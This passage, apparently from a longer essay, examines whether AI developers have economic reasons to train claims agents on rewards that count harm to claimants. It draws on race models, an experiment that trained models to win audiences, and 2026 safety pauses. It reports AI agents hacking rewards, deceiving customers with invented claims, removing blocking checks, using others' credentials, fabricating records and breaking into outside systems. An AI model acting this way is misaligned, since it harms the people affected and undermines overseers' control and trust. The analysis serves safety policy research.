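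But the rival has to notice the change. If that takes three years, the threat works only if the firm values next year's dollar at 67 cents or more, and if the rival never notices, the threat is useless. Insurers can see an agent's price and its rate of closed files, but neither they nor a competing developer can see the reward function used to train it.

The shared loss may instead occur only once. Suppose a collapse in public trust costs each firm 25, whether one or both firms caused it, and let s be 10. If its rival uses the welfare-sensitive reward, a firm earns 44.7 by doing the same and 35 by switching to the task-completion reward. If its rival uses the task-completion reward, the firm earns 9.7 by keeping the welfare-sensitive reward and 25 by switching. Each firm does best by matching its rival, so its choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. Credible reassurance that the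 other will use the welfare-sensitive reward could lead both firms to use it, without any change to the payoffs.

### Models of races to build AI

Economists and AI researchers have built more elaborate models of the same conflict. Most deal with catastrophes and the speed of development, so they apply to the choice of reward only by analogy.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of precautions q between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability q and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team dislikes a rival's success as much as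 a disaster.

Suppose the n teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth q·e more to it than losing. It also adds the same amount to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

q = μ/(e·n)

or at full precautions if the formula gives more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. For μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

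| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the danger here, with one exception. When μ is high and teams know only their own capability, adding teams makes a disaster less likely, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many others.

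Losing is less harmful in the market for claims agents than in this race, because several vendors can stay in business at once, so the pressure to cut corners is weaker. But vendors also have less selfish reason to be careful. A disaster in the model ruins the team that causes it, while a vendor whose agent wrongly refuses claims can stay profitable.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and a disaster costs everyone. They write a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster as

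odds = A · (computing spent on safety)^α · (performance)^(−θ)

Performance grows as the computing spent on it raised to the power β. A high θ means a large safety tax, because a more capable system is harder to make safe. If α and β are both 0.5, doubling all spending multiplies the odds by about 1.19 when θ is 0.5, but by about 0.71 when θ is 2. With identical developers, cheaper computing therefore increases safety only if θ is below α/β. Jensen and colleagues add that θ may be low or negative where the market rewards only safe products, citing self-driving cars as an example.

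They also find that a big enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend on safety. A modest subsidy often does harm. They checked these claims by solving the model numerically for many settings, but don't claim to have proved them. The result for a dominant developer also assumes that the developer has something to lose from a disaster and no other reason to hurry.

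*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a more recent model, separates the pressure to win from the temptation to ignore harm to others. Three labs each choose how much of their computing to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. Under a rule that binds everyone, the labs would accept another month of delay if it lowered the total hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab would accept the same delay only if it lowered the hazard by about 8.3 points. About 0.5 points of the difference arise because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates, and 7.5 because a month's lead improves its chance of winning the prize. The 0.5 corresponds roughly to the part of the loss that falls on the rival in the two-firm game, and the 7.5 to s.

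| | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 18 | 75% |
| Three labs, prize independent of speed | 55 | 12% |
| One rule for all labs | 69 | 6% |

Removing the contest for the prize closes about 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If each lab first has to count all the hazard it creates, removing the contest closes only about 39 percent of the original gap. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing would produce the assumed pace, and took the 18 months and the 75 percent from someone else's scenario. The table illustrates how the two forces multiply each other but doesn't measure how strong they are in reality. When Gan makes the contest half as decisive, the risk from racing falls to 49 percent.

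Competition can also lead firms to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. In the kind of equilibrium the paper mainly studies, the firms race if the risk is low, may either race or pace themselves if it is intermediate, and pace themselves if it is high. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) likewise finds that when disaster risk is high relative to profits, firms prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop.

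Poor treatment of insurance claimants is closer to the low-risk case, because it rarely threatens to end a developer's profits. Under the models, developers are therefore more likely to restrain themselves voluntarily when a danger could destroy their own companies than when the harm is scattered among people who aren't their customers.

The models differ on whether information about capabilities makes competition safer. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose once, so knowing that a rival is close only increases the temptation to take risks, while firms that choose repeatedly can use what they see to enforce restraint. Choosing a reward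 function is closer to the repeated case, since developers keep training new versions of their agents.

### How people behave in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people race by repeatedly choosing between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

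The preregistered predictions failed. Players took the unsafe option about as often at a maximum risk of 90 percent as at 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 players, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had. Falling behind also seemed to encourage it, but that link was weaker and reached statistical significance in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

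If managers react the same way, one developer's switch to a cheaper reward could spread even where the payoffs don't require it. The experiment offers only modest support for that, because the players weren't running companies and they bore the risks they took, whereas a callous claims agent mostly harms other people. Fernández Domingos and Han also cite work arguing that competition may undermine cooperation on responsible AI development, including a 2019 paper by Askell and colleagues.

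### Training models to win an audience

The models above assume that the option that wins the race does more harm. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested a version of that assumption on two fairly small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The language models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. They were instructed to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

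For each of 1,024 training examples per task, a model wrote competing messages. GPT-4o mini played 20 people, who each commented on the messages and chose one. The researchers then trained the model to write like the message that most of the simulated people chose. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict their comments. Another model, GPT-4o, checked messages about new products, candidates and stories for several kinds of harm.

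These are the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version minus 50 percent, in percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain | Harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Deceptive or unfair selling | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Deceptive or unfair selling | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Numbers not in the source | 5.7% | 7.2% |
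| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Numbers not in the source | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Numbers not in the source | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Numbers not in the source | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Both models also used more populist language in the campaign statements and encouraged unsafe acts more often in the posts. Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the description didn't mention the material. In another, a post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78.

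The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look more consistent than it was. It pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0 percent is a relative increase in Llama's rate, from 2.3 to 2.6 percent, or about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. GPT-4o judged the pitches three times, and in two rounds Llama's rate was 2.54 percent both before and after training, so the whole increase comes from one round. The models' use of invented numbers is better evidence, especially in Qwen's social media posts, where the rate nearly tripled after training and was close to 4.8 percent in every round of judging.

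El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Training raised win rates by about as much as before or more. Misleading sales pitches and populist language increased again, by an average of 18 and 19 percent of their starting rates, respectively. But invented numbers in campaign statements didn't increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. A model can therefore learn to win without becoming worse in every respect, and which behaviors worsen depends partly on the audience.

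### From simulated audiences to real markets

The simulated customers included fictional characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*. More importantly, they chose once and never received the product, so they couldn't return a case that turned out not to be silicone, leave a bad review or avoid the seller next time. Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot became misleading under similar conditions and improved once the judge saw the outcome of the purchase. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish made-up claims, which would reduce the problem.

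One set of the simulation's results was also tested on people. Thirty-eight participants compared descriptions of 49 products and preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent, which is close to the gain in the simulation. This is good evidence that the training made the descriptions more appealing, but the participants bought nothing and had no way to discover a false claim. The statistical test also treated all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24, so the result is less certain than the reported p-value suggests.

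A simulated audience would be more realistic if shoppers let AI agents buy for them. El and Zou point out that sellers would then be trying to persuade a language model in the real market too. But a buyer's agent could check a seller's claims against reviews or a manufacturer's website, which the simulated customers couldn't do.

The experiment also doesn't test how developers choose a reward. El and Zou chose to reward winning and compared the trained models with untrained ones. They didn't train a model on winning and honesty together, so their results don't show how many sales an honest model would have lost. OpenAI's training service rejected their attempt to train GPT-4o mini on the election task as unsafe, though it accepted the other two tasks. A company that sells AI models can evidently refuse some training that would help its customers compete.

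The human result allows a rough comparison with the two-firm game. If buyers in a $100 million market split 56.2 to 43.8 instead of evenly, the firm with the more persuasive agent would take $6.2 million from its rival. That is below the $9.7 million threshold, and some of it would come from better writing rather than deception. But a shopper spends only the price of one watch case, while an insurer usually gives its whole contract to one vendor. If most insurers picked the agent with the slightly higher score, the same small advantage could shift far more than $9.7 million between the firms.

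## Whether developers adopt a better reward once it exists

Suppose researchers published a welfare-sensitive reward that worked for claims agents and that a developer could afford to use without losing out to its rivals. Developers might still not use it, as Byrnes warns in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. The safety methods that companies have adopted or cut back so far give some evidence about when developers are likely to pass up such a reward.

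### Four conditions for adoption

A developer is likely to use a known method if it works at full scale, fits the existing training process, is affordable, and has a benefit the developer can see before release.

The main doubt about rewards based on simulated outcomes is whether they work at scale. Liang and colleagues trained small chatbots on 10,000 comparisons, while the claims agent in the earlier example needs a million scored attempts. DeepSeek limited its learned rewards to 400 steps, which suggests that a grader can work in a small trial and still fail in a long commercial run.

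The benefit can also take a long time to show. Suppose 6 percent of claimants give up on valid claims under the old agent and 4 percent under the new one. The developer has to follow up about 950 claimants per agent for that difference to be twice its standard error, since (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.04 × 0.96)/0.01² is 948. At $20 each, the 1,900 follow-ups cost $38,000. The 90-day wait costs far more, about $5 million if the developer already sells an older agent and the new one would raise sales by 20 percent.

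A reward fits existing training if it returns a number for each attempt within seconds or minutes. AI graders and simulated outcomes meet this condition, but a survey of claimants doesn't. Developers may skip even profitable work that fails it. DeepSeek, for example, did little large-scale training on software engineering because the tests ran too slowly.

Developers can reject a method because of its cost even if it meets the other three conditions. This seems to have happened to the stronger version of Facebook's system for demoting posts that were "bad for the world".

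### Patching what people can see

Byrnes describes a "usual agent debugging loop" in which developers change the reward or the training environment whenever an agent misbehaves. This loop suggests how companies can prosper without a better reward. One of his examples is a boat in a racing game that scored points by spinning in circles instead of following the course. Programmers could add rewards for checkpoints or remove the objects that earned the boat its points. Either change might make the boat race properly without the programmers having to work out how to make an agent care about what they wanted.

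Byrnes doubts that early warnings would lead companies to look for a deeper solution. He thinks developers would train away the visible sign, count that as a success and carry on. As evidence, he points to the lack of alarm over death threats from Microsoft's Bing chatbot and over the deceptiveness of OpenAI's o3. He expects patches to be enough for o3, because developers can detect flagrant lying as easily as a wrong answer in mathematics.

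Suppose the claims agent has ten harmful shortcuts. The insurer notices eight of them because they cause errors in its files, and those eight do 40 percent of the harm to claimants. After several rounds of patching, reported faults fall to zero and the agent sells better, but 60 percent of the harm remains. The harm could even grow if the patches push the agent toward the two unnoticed shortcuts.

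The commenter mentioned earlier hopes commercial pressure will force a deeper solution, because reward hacking also spoils an agent's work. Byrnes had suggested that an owner could withhold a reward until the work had clearly succeeded. The commenter objects that human checking is slow and expensive enough to destroy most of the value of automation.

Byrnes answers that the AI still does all the work if people judge a large project only once, at the end, and that people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. If nobody discovers that the output is bad, the company can still profit from it.

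Byrnes's argument is stronger than the commenter's in the case of the claims agent, because the insurer can check whether files are in order, but the agent's failures toward claimants mostly don't show up in those files. The commenter's hope is more plausible for faults that ruin the product itself.

OpenAI now runs an organised version of the loop. When it identifies a new kind of failure, it often builds a fixed set of tests and applies them to later models, according to *How we measure alignment*, published in December. The tests cover agents that bypass restrictions, mislead users about obstacles, take destructive actions, obey unauthorised requests from other agents or break OpenAI's rules of behaviour. OpenAI also gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to search for failures that ordinary use might not reveal. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing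 checks that blocked their progress, and making up replacement records without telling the user.

This weakens Byrnes's point a little, because developers can look for hidden faults rather than only wait for complaints. But models are getting better at recognising artificial tests, and OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour. The listed failures also mostly concern users and computer systems, so an agent that refused valid claims because receipts were missing, as the insurer's policy allows, could pass all of these tests.

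### Cheap fixes and profitable ones

Training on human preferences met all four conditions. It was cheap next to pretraining, and it visibly improved the answers that customers paid for.

Fixing graders and training tasks also helps sales. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) cites pretending to have finished a task as an example of the most common failures in use. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to admit its limits or ask for clarification when a task was impossibly large or unclear. This training directly benefits buyers who pay for finished work.

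OpenAI also tried a more ambitious method, teaching versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about written rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions, in which a model withholds or distorts relevant information, fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and OpenAI cautions that the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised that they were being tested.

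Changing the training prompt is cheaper still, because the developer leaves the faulty reward in place and doesn't pay to repair it. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable. A model that does so is following an instruction, and is less likely to develop a general habit of misbehaving. The AI safety group Redwood Research says in *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* that Anthropic probably trained Claude Opus 4.6 this way. Redwood adds that this model still exploits graders on impossible tasks, and that misbehaviour spread somewhat in an experiment despite the changed prompts.

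OpenAI also restricts what its graders may read. Its policy is not to directly score a model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before it answers. This reasoning often reveals an intention to cheat, and scoring it could teach the model to hide that intention, the same danger as with the probes described earlier. The policy has few drawbacks apart from the lost training signal.

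OpenAI accidentally broke its policy against grading models' chains of thought (CoT) during training. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, it reports that a new automated system found such grading in the training of several released models, from GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss in how well people could monitor the models' reasoning, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with the analysis. A company can therefore break its own rule about rewards through several releases without noticing, so a promise to use a welfare-sensitive reward would also need checking.

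| Practice | Main cost to the developer | Who can see the benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | Labels and a little computing | Users | Widely adopted |
| Repairs to graders and tasks | Expert time | Buyers | Adopted, with faults remaining |
| Changed training prompts | Almost nothing | The developer | Probably adopted by Anthropic |
| No grading of the chain of thought | A lost training signal, plus checks | The developer | Adopted by OpenAI, then broken by accident |
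| Facebook's stronger demotion of harmful posts | Fewer visits | Users, to some extent | Replaced by a weaker version |

Each of the four practices that AI developers adopted was cheap or improved something customers pay for. None scores an agent on what later happens to people outside the conversation.

### A safer outlet for reward hacking

Redwood's own proposal is for developers who keep using imperfect rewards. Redwood suggests giving a model a "spillway" motivation, a limited wish to score well on the current task. The name comes from the spillway of a dam, which carries flood water away safely before it can damage the dam. The developer would teach the model this wish before reinforcement learning, for example with specially written documents. When the model later exploited a grader, training would ideally strengthen this wish rather than something more dangerous, such as a long-term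 desire for power.

Once the agent is in use, the developer tells it that it will get the maximum score whatever it does. Wanting a high score then gives it no reason to prefer one action over another, so it chooses based on its other motives.

The proposal needs some concern for people to survive training, and Redwood calls this a key uncertainty. The earlier formula, T + w·H, shows why if T is now the score the agent expects instead of task success. In the storm-damage example, refusing at once scores 1 during training, while writing to the claimant scores 0.6 and does 1 unit of good. If w, the weight on people's welfare, is 0.1, refusing totals 1 and writing totals 0.7, so the agent refuses. In use, both options score 1, so writing totals 1.1 and the agent writes. If w is 0, the options tie in use and the agent has no reason to help the claimant.

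Redwood thinks the method might work where changed prompts fail. A prompt that always permits exploiting the grader carries no useful information, so training may teach the model to ignore it and exploit every grader. A motive the model already has when reinforcement learning begins might last longer. But neither method would stop a purely automatic habit, such as ending a program early whenever that makes the tests pass.

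Talking about scores may also make the model exploit graders sooner and more often during training. The model may learn to work hard only for a score and put in less effort once the developer has promised the maximum. An insurer, for example, wouldn't want an agent that treated claimants kindly but gave up on difficult files.

The method should be cheap and fit existing training. Redwood also thinks it could make models more useful for work that is hard to check, which would give developers a selfish reason to try it. But when Redwood published the idea, it was still running experiments and had no results to report, so we don't yet know whether the method meets the condition about scale.

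### Costly decisions in 2026

The year's events provide evidence both for and against the economic argument. In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its main safety commitments, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely matches premise 5, because the company made pausing depend on how close its rivals are.

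In the summer's security failures, AI agents at both companies got into other organisations' systems during tests. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into four services besides Hugging Face. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. It did this only six months after dropping its pledge, so written commitments may be a poor guide to how a company will act after a visible failure.

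OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says the largest planned run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August. OpenAI also moved risky work into more isolated computer systems, at what it called "great cost and delays" to its research. New monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

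OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October. OpenAI also gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra that month. In November, the company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow its releases. It had still published safety reports on GPT-6.2 by December, so holding back Astra didn't stop the series for long.

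For the illustrative company with sales of $100 million a year, a two-week delay would cost about $3.8 million, and monitoring at 20 percent of its $10 million computing bill would cost another $2 million. The total of $5.8 million is slightly more than the $5.3 million shortfall that made the welfare-sensitive reward unprofitable. The comparison is rough because OpenAI hasn't published what its own measures cost, but it suggests that developers sometimes accept costs about as large as those a better reward might involve.

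Developers adopted a better reward when the harm was public and threatened their own business, which fits the race models. They face no such pressure when a claimant gives up on a valid claim.

Most of the changes concerned containment and monitoring, but OpenAI says it is also improving its reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour in more kinds of task, and training models to be more honest about their actions. It has published no figures showing how much these rewards changed, and the unsafe behaviour it describes is mainly deception, reward hacking and unauthorised access. None of the changes involves scoring an agent on how outsiders fare after it has done its job correctly.

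The Alignment Forum post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* criticises how companies end internal pauses and argues that they should publish their criteria for adequate safeguards before deciding whether they have met them. Otherwise they may adopt measures that work for a few months and then fail against a much more capable model. The debugging loop carries the same risk when developers fix only the latest incident.

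### Shared graders and outside inspection

Sharing a better reward could lower its cost to each developer. Suppose five developers split the $200,000 cost of following up 10,000 claimants, and each used the resulting grader to score a million attempts for $20,000. Each would pay $60,000 and, if the grader was ready when training began, would lose no time. Each would still lose $2 million from lower task success, bringing its total cost to $2.06 million. That is less than the $3 million in savings an insurer might notice during a three-month trial, so a developer could recover its costs even with a sceptical buyer.

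Sharing would also spread the grader's mistakes. If it scored reassuring phrases too highly, all five agents would learn to use them. The developers would need to reserve some real follow-ups only for testing the agents.

Audits could also help by revealing changes of reward sooner. In the earlier repeated game between two developers, the threat of retaliation weakened the longer a change went unnoticed. A yearly inspection of reward functions would therefore make cooperation easier, without requiring either firm to publish its methods.

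OpenAI has begun to let outsiders examine its training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes agreements the company signed with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will send a team of six for four months. It had argued in July for independent assessments of training runs. Among other things, it will test OpenAI's claim that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, and it will publish a report on training incentives. METR, another testing organisation, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models' internal activity.

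Apollo's work comes closest to an audit of rewards, because its access includes training data and records of changes to training. But an agent could be completely loyal to OpenAI and still have no concern for claimants. Mowshowitz also argues that the arrangements fall well short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The evaluators can't read internal messages, and they can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the programme as a retreat from the pledge.

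### Rules that reach the reward

The main American AI agreement leaves the choice of training rewards to the companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document that six technology companies signed voluntarily on 29 September. They agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and to prevent unintended access to other systems. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the deadlines that the companies and the administration set on 3 December. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. The companies committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date.

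None of these milestones concerns how a company scores its agents or what happens to the people affected. The quality of the auditors is also uncertain. Avani Desai, whose company Schellman sells AI audits, claims in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord has a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force. That would make the promises harder to break, but a developer could keep all of them while training a claims agent only to close files.

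Developers' own safety documents have a similar focus. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on harmful manipulation, loss of control, security and serious incidents. Controls on those dangers affect a reward when it makes one of them more likely, but they would usually not cover slow harm to claimants. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* is more directly relevant because it argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI says it is still working toward full safety cases, which set out evidence and arguments about risk. The safety documentation could state what the reward measures, whom the agent affects and how the developer checked the outcomes for those people. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's Reward Reports would record much of the same information.

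Liability can change which agent insurers buy without any rule about rewards. In the earlier example, the better agent was worth buying once insurers bore even a small share of claimants' losses. The developer could then decide how to train it, and a court would only need to judge how the insurer had treated the claimant. The claimant would still have to prove that the insurer had refused the claim unfairly, which would be easier if insurers had to keep the agent's logs and follow up a random sample of refused claims.
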